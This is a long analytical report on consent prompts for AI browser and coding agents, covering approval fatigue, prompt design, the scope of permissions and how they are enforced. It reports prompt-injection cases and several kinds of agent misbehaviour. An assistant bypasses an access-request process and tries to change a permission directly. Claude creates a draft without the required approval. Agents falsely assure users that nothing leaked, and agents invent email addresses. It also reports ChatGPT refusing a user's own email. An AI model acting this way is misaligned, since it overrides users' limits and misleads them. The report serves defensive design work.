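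Participants who saw one general notice at the start noticed a problem 8.6% of the time. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% with a dialog that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious and required them to acknowledge it. Li and colleagues report that 2.7% of people correctly identified the attack. The paper's method section lists 101, 103 and 99 people in the three warning groups, but its results count 183, 60 and 60, so the exact rates are uncertain.

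The interrupting dialog should be easier to heed than a routine consent prompt, because it appears only when something looks wrong. It helped most when participants could easily check the output. Noticing rose from 6.3% under the opening notice to 40% under the dialog with an agent that wrote cover letters, but only from 9.3% to 15% with the email agent. The email result is more relevant here because the invoice task begins in a mailbox.

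### What programmers say and what they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle consent prompts from coding agents. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The percentages add up to more than 100 because people could describe more than one habit.

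The survey's respondents appear far more attentive than the people in Anthropic's study. If nearly half of a group read every request carefully, the group should refuse more than 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. The two studies involved different people, and the survey's respondents were recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, which may have attracted developers with a special interest in the subject. People also tend to overrate their own diligence. Salerno and colleagues warn that more respondents have probably become less careful over time than the third who admitted it.

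The answers are more useful for showing which requests people look at closely. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read than change things. In the invoice task, a user with these habits would focus on the form submission and give little attention to the agent entering the mailbox. Yet 58.9% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Someone could quickly approve a prompt that asks only whether the agent may use a website, even though they would have refused if it had mentioned their email.

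People may also look carefully and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, failed visibly on others, and on the rest contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers were reviewing finished work, not answering consent prompts, but both require a person to decide whether to accept something plausible.

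Programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Neglect explains few of the misses, because in 65 of the 71 cases the programmer did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 40 cases the programmer examined a risk specific to the task. That check produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and the programmer recognised it in 30. In 23 cases the extra check was generic, such as running the supplied example again. A person who confirms the website's address on a consent prompt but doesn't read the contents of the form makes a similar mistake.

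Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The share of defects fixed also rose with skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers, though only six people were beginners and seven were advanced.

Technical skill may help people judge an action once they examine it, but it does not seem to make them more suspicious in the first place. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants with technical expertise noticed compromised agents slightly less often than other users, 6.8% against 9.6% with the opening notice. Akhawe and Felt likewise found signs that technically skilled users ignored browser warnings more often.

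### Habituation, workload or trust

The term "approval fatigue" covers several possible causes. With habituation, users respond less to a prompt the more it repeats, whatever it contains. With workload, they pay less attention because they are busy, hurried or facing too many requests. With trust, they think the agent is usually right, so checking seems unnecessary. These causes call for different remedies. A new prompt design might overcome habituation, but it would do little for a user who is in a hurry or who, with some reason, trusts the agent.

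Habituation has the most direct evidence. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment that scanned people's brains as they saw the same security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the brain's visual processing centre had fallen by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. Attention recovers after a period without the warning, and changing the warning's appearance also helps. However, *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) includes a 2019 attempt to repeat an earlier study of habituation to security warnings, and that attempt apparently could not reproduce the original data. It was not an exact repetition, because it added a cash incentive and used a different statistical test.

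The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with habituation but also with the other causes. After 50 prompts, a tester has been working longer and may want to finish. The tester has also seen the agent propose about 50 acceptable commands, which is some evidence that the next one will be acceptable too. An experiment could separate these causes by changing the prompt's appearance late in the session, giving some testers a break, or having the agent make an obvious mistake. Anthropic reports no such variations.

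Whatever builds up during a session also explains only a limited part of the result. The fall is about 12 percentage points, but about 83% of testers were already approving the dangerous command early on. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts, cared little about a test environment, or been concentrating on the coding task, and some may not have understood the command.

Dissanayake and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of an obvious mistake. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. One failure seems to lower programmers' trust in the agent, and one success seems to restore it. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and across all task orders, programmers did about equally well whether the silent defect came before a visible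 failure (39%) or after one (40%).

Li and colleagues asked participants about trust and stress. People who had little trust in the agent's correctness during the task noticed the attack 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% of those with more trust. Stress made almost no difference, with rates of 8.4% and 8.2%. This suggests that trust explains missed attacks better than workload does, but noticing something odd would itself lower a person's trust, so the cause may run the other way. The paper also gives inconsistent results for trust before the task, which made no difference in one analysis but was lower among those who noticed the attack in another. Stress is also a poor measure of workload, because someone absorbed in a task can miss a great deal without feeling stressed.

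The same experiment suggests that prompts can increase trust in an agent. Participants who missed the attack often reported more trust in the agent afterwards, and the increase tended to be larger among those who had seen the reminders or the interrupting dialog. Some took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

The evidence that workload stops people from reading prompts is mostly self-reported. Salerno and colleagues quote a developer who, with three hours to deliver, would read nothing and test the result later, and another who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." Their respondents report several causes at once. For example, 31.8% watch the agent less closely after it has proved reliable, and interviewees who had stopped reading prompts mentioned both familiarity and the number of prompts. None of these studies tested the effect of workload directly by varying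 the number of prompts while keeping the task the same.

Some approvals that look like fatigue are not caused by repetition. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers shown an ordinary short prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Each person made only 12 decisions, so they had little time to get used to the prompts, and half of all the requests were malicious, so they had good reason to stay alert. Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave them more information, which suggests that the short prompt's lack of detail was part of the problem. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to matter more in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare.

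None of these experiments observed people answering consent prompts in their own browsers, on their own accounts, over weeks or months. If repetition is the main reason people stop reading prompts, they should answer more carefully when a browser asks twice per invoice than when a coding agent asks about its fiftieth command. If trust is the main reason, asking less often will not solve the problem, and attention will fall as agents improve, because a user who has seen a year of correctly filed invoices would reasonably expect the next one to be correct.

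## Does a prompt tell people enough to decide?

A user who reads every consent prompt can still approve something harmful, because the prompt may lack the facts that matter. A typical prompt names the agent's next step, such as a command, a click or a website, and the user has to work out the consequences.

### Commands without their effects

The clearest examples come from coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents mishandling files on people's computers between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158, the agent had done harm, and the rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

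Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, so they had no prompt to read. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. At least six reports involved both problems.

One of the paper's examples is a prompt from OpenAI's Codex, shown after the user asked it to replace a word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense script to check whether the file existed, make the replacement and search for the result, but not the file's text before and after the change. It also included an option to stop being asked about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place.

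Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Approving `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever code the setup script contains. `cargo build` compiles a project, but if the project depends on malicious code, the build can also read the user's SSH key, a file used to log in to other computers. Even a programmer who knows what both commands are for may not know what they will do in a particular case.

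Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to approve everything. The reports are consistent with this, but they can't separate the effects of poor information and frequent prompting. They also can't show how often prompts mislead people in ordinary work, because someone who approves an opaque command that turns out to be harmless has nothing to report.

Users would also want to know whether they can reverse an action. Among the cases where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% was easy to repair. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system, YoloFS, that lets the agent run commands but keeps its changes apart from the real files. The user sees a list of what the agent changed, deleted or renamed, and accepts or rejects the changes. YoloFS still asks before the agent reads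 a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less.

When a user submits a supplier's form, the effect happens on the supplier's computers, so the browser can't let the user inspect it first and then reject it.

Another option is to have the agent describe the effect of each action in plain words, but agents do not reliably describe their own actions. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 sessions in which a browser agent's behaviour had leaked private information. In 34.5% of them, the agent's final message assured the user that it had disclosed no personal details or account information. These messages were closing summaries, but a consent prompt written by the same model could contain the same false assurance.

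### Steps that look acceptable one at a time

Even an accurate description of the next step may not give the user enough to decide. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who connects the file to the step that created it can see that sending it would break the user's restriction.

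Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt in a study published in November 2026. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each kind. Each volunteer judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing. The first prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

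The fourth prompt contained the same facts as the third but arranged them to show the consequence. It quoted the user's restriction, then stated in one place that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. It highlighted the steps behind that statement so the volunteer could check them. It did not label the request a violation, so the volunteer still had to decide whether it was one.

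| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first prompt and the third, and by another 8.3 when the same facts were organized around the consequence. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimate the second fall at 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. With 20 people per prompt, the study can't establish that the arrangement helps.

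The consequence prompt also did not help in the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the consequence prompt. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

Fuller prompts also have drawbacks. Volunteers took about twice as long to decide with the consequence prompt as with the short description, rated the work as more demanding, and refused more legitimate requests. If one request in a thousand were unsafe, then at the rates in this study, switching from the short description to the consequence prompt would prevent an average of about one unsafe action per 3,000 requests, and users would refuse nearly 180 more legitimate ones. Both numbers would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where people have less reason to be suspicious.

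The volunteers saw correct summaries, which a real product could not guarantee. In a separate test without volunteers, the software behind the prompt detected 107 of 120 violations. When some records of the agent's steps were missing, it detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69 with complete records. A user who trusts a summary that omits the violation could do worse than one who reads the log. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for a study that shows people wrong summaries.

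### Permission to read

The agent had access to the auditor's data well before it asked to send anything. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* (December 2025) described a study of how people answer requests for their data. It reported that about 95% of participants had allowed automatic sharing at least once and about 90% had shared information the task didn't need.

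In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant on a purpose-built website, and excluded two for invalid responses. In 20 scenarios, participants chose whether to share each kind of data always, share it this time, withhold it this time, or never share it. In five scenarios the assistant also asked for data it did not need. The data was fictional, so participants risked nothing by sharing it. But they had first answered questions about their privacy concerns, and every request came with a warning that the agent might collect too much.

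Oversharing was even more common than the news report suggested. Only 3.0% of participants never shared unneeded data, and 90% shared some in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. The paper gives two figures for automatic sharing, 95.1% and 82.8%, in consecutive sentences without explaining the difference. The lower figure matches the scenarios in which the assistant asked only for what it needed.

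The proportion of participants who chose "always share" at least once fell from about 83% to about 74% when the assistant asked for too much, and Help Net Security took this as a sign that mistakes trigger a protective instinct. However, participants saw only five scenarios with unneeded data and fifteen without, so they had fewer chances to choose "always share" when the data was unneeded. The rise in refusals is better evidence, because the proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8% despite the smaller number of scenarios.

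Participants shared a piece of data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought the assistant needed it, and about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. A prompt that gives a reason for reading something could therefore help people decide, but a false reason would also be persuasive.

Participants also withheld sensitive data that the task required, including Social Security numbers (46.3% of the time), passport information (54.0%) and a child's name (65.1%). Wu and colleagues class this as giving too little permission, but it isn't always a mistake. Someone may prefer to do without a service, and the paper notes that a made-up name would sometimes work as well as a child's real one.

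Wu and colleagues then tested whether software could predict these choices, so that an assistant would not need to ask. Their system combined a language model, which saw the person's earlier answers, with a method that learns from people who answer similarly. It predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions correctly, while always predicting "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time. With no record of the person's earlier answers, the system was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always predicting "share".

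When the system made only its most confident predictions, it was right 94.4% of the time, but these covered 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest. When it had to answer every request, it would have shared about 15% of the data that people wanted to withhold. The test also excluded answers where participants chose to decide again next time, which are probably the hardest to predict.

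Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose. A system that copied the participants perfectly would overshare as often as they did.

These participants were asked about particular items, such as a passport number, so they had more information than a browser prompt covering a whole mail site would give them.

### Typing can be enough to send

The next gap is between filling in a form and submitting it. A web page can run scripts, small programs that react to what a visitor does, and many of them come from companies other than the site's owner. A script can read a form field and send its contents elsewhere before anyone submits the form.

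*Leaky Forms* (Senol, Acar and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the 100,000 most popular websites collect email addresses and passwords before a visitor submits a form. The researchers' software filled in these fields and monitored the traffic without submitting the forms. Tracking, marketing or analytics companies received the email address on 1,844 sites when the researchers browsed from the European Union and on 2,950 when they browsed from the United States. On 52 sites, scripts that record visitors' sessions collected passwords, apparently by accident.

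*Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) shows that the practice has continued. The researchers sampled 15,000 of the million most popular sites and again left the forms unsubmitted. Scripts from other companies were set up to detect key presses on 38.52% of the sites, often for ordinary purposes. On at least 3.18%, the scripts sent what the researchers had typed to another company's server. That included email addresses on 1.09% of sites, and the researchers later received marketing emails at addresses they had typed but never submitted. The 3.18% figure is a minimum because it covers only text captured through key presses and sent in a form the researchers could recognise.

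The two studies used different methods and samples of sites, so comparing them can't establish whether the problem has grown or shrunk. Neither used an AI agent. An agent that inserts a whole value at once may produce no key presses for these scripts to detect, but Munir and colleagues note that scripts can also read a field's contents directly.

So in the invoice task, an advertising company could already have the user's details by the time a prompt appears at step 10, when the agent is about to submit. This wouldn't happen on most sites, but the user can't easily tell which sites are the exceptions.

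The form may also ask for something the user never meant to provide. For *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built mock websites for job applications, shopping returns, travel bookings and medical forms. They gave each agent a summary that lacked one detail the form required, along with access to more private records. The sites used no hidden instructions, only help text suggesting that extra information would be useful. Agents often searched the private records for the missing detail and then submitted other information they found there, including details of relatives and travelling companions. Agents that completed the form averaged about 37% on a scale where 100% means submitting every kind of private information the researchers tracked. The models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the newest.

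Cheong and colleagues argue that asking the user before submission would do little, because the agent has already read the private records and the user sees a form that looks complete. They did not test this with users, and the results of their own defence are partial evidence against it. In that defence, a second AI model compared each field with the user's summary just before submission and cleared optional fields whose contents did not come from the summary. This removed more than 96% of the disclosure. A check just before submission can therefore work if the page has not already sent the text and the checker knows where each value came from, which a completed form doesn't show the user.

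A prompt about a form would not cover disclosures that involve no form. *SPILLage* (2026) includes clicks, filters and scrolling among the ways a web agent can reveal too much. In one example, an agent reveals something about the user by scrolling through a shop's "Single Mom Party Supplies" section, without typing anything.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's models, treats typing sensitive data into a form as disclosing it. The June 2026 version told developers to have the agent ask before it types such data into a form or opens a web address containing it, unless the user has already approved that specific use. Sensitive data includes contact and financial information, so the rule covers much of an invoice. The agent should also ask every time it submits something to a third party, a prompt that OpenAI's guide to its Chrome extension does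 not mention. OpenAI has since shortened the developer guide but kept the rule that typing sensitive information counts as sending it.

### Rewriting one prompt

OpenAI also advises that a request to share sensitive data should state what the agent will share, who will receive it and why. Salerno and colleagues found that the software practitioners they studied also care whether they can undo an action and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. "Submit this form?" covers none of this. A better prompt for the invoice task would appear at step 9, before the agent types anything. For an imaginary supplier called Harlow Paper, it might look like this:

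| Part of the prompt | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Question | Enter these details in a form on harlowpaper.example? |
| Data | Invoice number: 4471. Invoice date: 3 November. Total including tax: £510.00, from the line marked "Subtotal". |
| Data you did not mention | Your mobile number, from your email signature. This field is optional. |
| Recipient | harlowpaper.example, where you are signed in. Scripts from two other companies can also read this page. |
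| Purpose | You asked: "Find Harlow Paper's latest invoice and query the delivery charge." |
| Can you undo it? | You can clear the form, but the site may keep anything typed into it. After submission, only Harlow Paper can delete the details. |
| Choices | Enter without the mobile number, enter everything, or cancel |

The prompt shows that the agent mistakenly put the subtotal in the field for the total with tax. It also shows the invoice's date, so a user who knows that Harlow Paper sent a corrected invoice a week later can see that the agent chose the wrong one. The user can leave out the mobile number without knowing whether the agent added it because the form has a field for it or because the agent followed an instruction in hidden text.

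Ordinary code in the browser can fill in the web address, field labels and values without relying on the agent's description of them. The prompt should state the purpose by quoting the user's own request, because a reason written by the agent could be both wrong and persuasive. It can describe only in general terms whether the action can be undone, because the browser cannot detect what a website stores.

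This prompt takes longer to read than "Submit this form?". Volunteers typically spent 33 seconds on Hossain and colleagues' consequence prompt. If each prompt took that long, asking at all eleven steps would take about six minutes, and many people could fill in the form themselves in that time.

Showing where each value came from is the hardest part to build. The browser can match an invoice number on the form to the same number in an email. But if the form has a box for explaining the query, the agent will write that text itself, perhaps drawing on several messages. Software can't reliably trace a paraphrase, so the prompt should show the full text and mark its source as unknown. It should do the same for a value that matches nothing the agent has read. In Cheong and colleagues' job application test, three of the six models made up an email address in every run when the summary didn't contain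 one.

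## What does a yes cover, and what enforces it?

Suppose the agent fixes its mistakes and shows the Harlow Paper prompt again, and the user clicks "Enter without the mobile number". The user has answered a question about one form on one site. The agent might type the three approved values and stop, or it might go on to submit the form, add the number later or treat the click as permission for next month's invoice. An approval protects the user only if it has definite limits and software outside the agent enforces them.

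### Scope, duration and withdrawal

The scope of an approval is the action it allows, the data the agent may use and the site or person that may receive it. An approval also has a duration and, ideally, a way for the user to withdraw it. Two buttons that take the same effort to click can differ greatly on all of these:

| Limit | "Enter without the mobile number" | "Always allow on harlowpaper.example" |
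|---|---|---|
| Action | Typing into one form | Nearly anything the agent can do on the site |
| Data | Three values from the invoice | Anything the agent has read |
| Recipient | The site, through this form | The site, through forms the user may never have seen |
| Duration | Until the agent has filled in the form | Until the user withdraws it |
| Withdrawal | Cancel before the agent types | Find the right settings page |

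Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, gives an example of a narrow approval in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. Emily, an imaginary employee, asks her company's assistant to get her viewing access to a dashboard. The assistant shows her the request it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. This authority expires if the agent doesn't use it. The request system checks the agent's submission against the record and accepts a match only once. A different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation.

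The design also handles a lost connection. If the system saves Emily's request but its reply never arrives, the agent can retry and receive the original tracking number without creating a second request. The invoice task needs a similar rule, because if Harlow Paper's site stops responding just after step 10, the agent can't tell whether the form went through. Without a retry rule, a one-time approval would either stop the agent from trying again or let it send the query twice.

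Users should also be able to approve part of a request. *Web User Agents*, an August 2026 draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, sets out duties for software that acts on the web for a person, including AI systems that perform automated actions. When a page asks for several permissions at once, the draft requires the browser to let the user grant only some of them and to make clear what the full set is. The rule covers requests from web pages, but the same reasoning applies when an agent asks for access to a mailbox, a supplier's site and a saved password together. W3C's members have not endorsed the draft, so browser makers are free to ignore it.

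Withdrawing permission stops only future actions. If the agent searched the mailbox in the morning and the user removes its access at noon, the messages it read may still be in the conversation the model is working from, and the agent could keep using them while the task runs. Ending the task as well would be safer, but nothing can retrieve details the agent has already typed into a website.

### Prompts from the model, the browser and the website

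The AI model that runs an agent can pause and ask for the user's consent in the conversation. In the simplest design, the same model decides whether to ask, describes the action, interprets the answer and carries out the action, so if it doesn't ask, the action goes ahead without consent.

When the browser raises the prompt, ordinary code holds the model's click, shows the user a dialog, and releases the click only if the user approves it. The code does this even if hostile text has caused the model to treat the click as already approved.

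Products can combine the two approaches because recognising a risky action and blocking it are separate steps. According to 9to5Google, Chrome uses both deterministic and model-based checks to trigger its confirmations. Code can enforce the user's answer whichever type of check triggers the prompt, but when a model-based check misses a purchase, there is no answer to enforce.

Prompts from the agent's own model suit unclear requests. If the user has two invoices from Harlow Paper and may mean either one, ordinary code can't work that out, but the model has read both and can ask. These prompts are less suited to prompt injection, where the hostile text has misled the same model that has to decide whether to ask.

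A website can also show a consent prompt. Cloudflare's *WebMCP* describes an experimental browser feature that lets a site offer functions for agents to call directly, such as one that books a room. On a demonstration hotel site, the booking function waits until the user selects "Confirm Reservation". The hotel knows which function makes a booking, so nobody has to guess what a button does. But a dishonest site can leave the prompt out. And if the confirmation button is on the page, an agent that can click there may be able to press it.

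### Who pressed the button

An approval doesn't show that the user consented if the agent could have given it. A browser can guard against this by drawing its dialogs outside the web page and rejecting clicks from the agent's tools, as long as it can identify those clicks. An agent that operates the whole desktop can move the mouse as a person would, so it may be able to click the browser's dialog itself.

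Biometric Update suggests that an ordinary signed-in session may be enough to confirm a routine request, while a riskier one should require something the agent cannot produce, such as a biometric check or a tap on a passkey (a sign-in credential that the user unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN). That would show that a person was there but not that they had read the prompt, and people who had to touch a fingerprint reader twenty times a day might do so as automatically as they click. The Cloud Security Alliance describes cases in which researchers got agentic browsers to act without the required approval.

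The approval should also cover only the exact content and recipient shown on the screen. Between the user's click and the agent's action, the page can change, the agent can revise a field, or the site can redirect the browser to another address. If the browser has stored only that the user said yes, the new contents go out under the old approval.

A safer browser would save the recipient and values it showed the user, compare them with what it is about to send, and ask again if they differed. It could also fill in the form itself from the saved values. Emily's company does something similar. Once the dashboard's approver agrees, the service that grants access takes the account, dashboard and access level from the saved record and ignores anything the agent reports.

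Matching has to allow some differences. A form may turn "3 November" into "03/11", and most forms send hidden fields that the user has no reason to care about. If every such difference caused another prompt, users would learn to click through the prompts. One reasonable rule would be to ask again when the recipient changes or when the submission includes any of the user's own information that was not on the screen.

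### Every route out

A matched approval for a form doesn't stop an agent from sending the same details by email. Vuppala's team ran into this problem while testing an assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, and within seconds the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly.

His remedy is to have the application that controls the permission refuse the request. In Emily's case, the dashboard application can identify the caller as the assistant, which has no right to grant access, so the application rejects the attempt whatever the assistant's reason. Two existing standards provide parts of this remedy. OAuth Token Exchange lets an agent call a service as itself on a named person's behalf, so the service receives both identities. Rich Authorization Requests lets a request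 name one action on one resource.

Agentic browsers can't rely on this arrangement, because websites treat the agent's clicks as the signed-in user's own. The browser handles the agent's actions before they reach any website, so it has to enforce the limits itself, on every site and tool the agent can use to send something.

Companies can already set an upper limit on what agents can do. According to Google Cloud, the business version of Chrome applies an employee's access controls to that employee's agents, so an agent can't export data that its user isn't allowed to export. The limit is useful but can be too broad for a given task, since an accounts clerk's agent may need only one of the thousands of invoices the clerk can see.

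### What researchers have proposed

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Many safeguards instead apply one company rule to everybody. The paper gives the example of a rule that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. That rule would be too strict for someone booking through a small travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

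Michael and Roesner began their review with 30 works and dropped nine that fell outside its scope. The remaining 21 date from 2024 to 2026 and consist of eight peer-reviewed papers, 12 preprints and one open-source program. Roesner co-wrote two of them, including the paper by Wu and colleagues on a system that predicts what people will share.

Michael and Roesner sorted the systems by how the user specifies a rule, how the software derives its own internal rule from that, and how it enforces the result:

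| Stage | Approaches, from least user control to most |
|---|---|
| Specifying | The user has no way to state a rule; writes it in plain language; labels data as private or public; chooses from a fixed list, such as always, once or never; builds it from structured parts; or writes a program |
| Deriving | The software ignores the user's input; a model predicts a rule from the request or its context; a model translates the user's stated rule; ordinary code translates it; or the software uses the rule exactly as stated |
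| Enforcing | The agent is trusted to comply; outside tools do the checking; a model judges compliance; a model writes checking code for each task; a model writes it once from the rule; ordinary code checks; or the user decides each time |

Deterministic enforcement guarantees that software applies its rule, but the user still has to trust that the rule matches their instruction. Suppose a user writes "Never give suppliers my phone number", and a model translates this into a rule about fields labelled "phone". Ordinary code will enforce that rule perfectly and still let the number through in a field labelled "contact".

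Twelve of the systems try to reduce the user's effort. Six accept rules in plain language, five predict the rules without asking for any, and Wu and colleagues' system learns from a limited set of earlier choices. Eleven state their rules in a formal system precise enough for mathematical analysis, and twelve enforce them deterministically. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system achieves all three aims, though they think one could. FORGE seems to be an exception, since it appears on their lists for all three. It accepts rules in plain language, uses a model to turn them into formal rules, and enforces those with ordinary code. The paper does not explain why FORGE falls short.

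None of the 21 comes with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Michael and Roesner argue that such a proof would be worth the effort because the code is a small part of the agent, and the proof would hold no matter how the much larger and less predictable model behaved.

Only three of the systems rely on the user's decision while the agent works. IsolateGPT and GAAP save each decision and apply it to later requests, while PRUDENTIA asks the user each time whether to override its default rules. Saving decisions reduces the number of prompts but turns a single answer into a standing permission, so users need a way to revoke it.

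Michael and Roesner found only six systems that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others adjust their rules according to what the user allows or denies, but offer no way to prevent or reverse the adjustment, so one hurried yes could affect the agent's behaviour indefinitely.

### What five products did

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controlled a remote browser. They opened new accounts and started each agent in a clean environment. Where they could, they granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder. For each permission, they asked for a task that needed it, repeated the task under every available setting, then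 withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent could still do the task.

Claude offered three settings for each Gmail action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the setting for creating drafts was "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the request was labelled as requiring no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what the software did. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

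An unsent draft does little harm, and the user had asked Claude to write one, so they might even prefer not to confirm it. But under this setting the software was supposed to ask first, and nothing told the user that the software had decided for them. The user could prevent this only by blocking the action altogether, because the remaining setting, "Always allow", produces even fewer prompts.

Michael and Roesner could not withdraw Cowork's access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, the only ways to remove access permanently were to use the operating system's own controls, where these existed, or to uninstall the app. A user who let Cowork delete files in a folder for one afternoon's work would therefore give it the same permission again by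 reopening that session later.

Michael and Roesner found no way for users to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The agent opened Gmail there without asking, for example, though it needed permission to do so in chat mode. OpenAI has since retired agent mode, and the cloud browser that replaced it asks about each new website by default.

Chat mode required approval for every action under a permission, and users could neither approve in advance nor turn the prompts off. Codex had an automated reviewer that was off by default and clearly labelled, but switching it on applied it to every tool in the session, so users could not let the reviewer decide on file edits while keeping decisions about email for themselves.

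Automated checks sometimes also blocked actions the user wanted. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email whose text imitated a common prompt injection, and it refused on safety grounds even though the user had written the message. The refusal was cautious, but it meant that the user's choice did not determine whether the email was sent.

These were hands-on trials of products from two companies, and such products change often, so the findings describe them as they were in early summer 2026. The findings fit an earlier survey of 18 web agents, cited by Michael and Roesner, in which Zhang and Wang found missing or deceptive ways to withdraw permission and access broader than users had approved on screen.

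### A restricted session for outside agents

In November 2026, Google engineers proposed that the browser enforce limits on agents made by other developers. Their proposal extends WebDriver BiDi, which W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* (2026) defines as a mechanism for controlling browsers remotely. Developers built it to test websites automatically. According to Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026), it assumes complete trust between the browser and the program sending commands, and so gives that program almost unlimited control. That level of control is sensible for a company testing its own site but becomes risky when an AI agent works in a person's signed-in accounts.

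Google's engineers would add a restricted session, in which an agent would start with only default permissions and have to ask for more. The browser would keep an access control list of the websites the agent may visit, the commands it may send, and the events (notices of what is happening in the browser) it may receive. Permissions could apply to the whole session or to particular tabs. The browser could also mark the tabs an agent was operating, so the user could revoke a permission, pause the session or stop the agent.

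The permissions Chrome is studying would separate reading from acting, so a user could let an agent read a page without clicking or typing there. In an example from Infobae, a user lets an agent compare products in an online shop but blocks the outside website that takes payment. TecnoAndroid's *Chrome studia permessi per agenti AI* points out that the browser would block a forbidden action even if the agent were convinced it had permission. A prompt raised by the agent's own model lacks this protection.

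In the invoice task, the user could allow the agent to read the mailbox and to read, click and type on Harlow Paper's site. If an email contained instructions to take the invoice to a stranger's website, the browser would refuse to open that site. The mailbox permission would still cover every message, because the list sets permissions for whole websites.

Permission to click is the hardest to limit, because the system can't tell by itself whether a button moves to the next page or deletes something. On Harlow Paper's site, the same permission would cover opening the query form, submitting it and cancelling the user's account. The proposal can keep an agent off a website or stop it from acting there, but someone or something else has to judge each click.

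Chrome already sets similar limits on its own agent. Google describes a software gating function that uses the task to decide which websites the agent may only read and which it may also act on, and excludes unrelated sites. Under the new proposal, the user or the browser would decide what to grant, which could give people more control but also more questions to answer.

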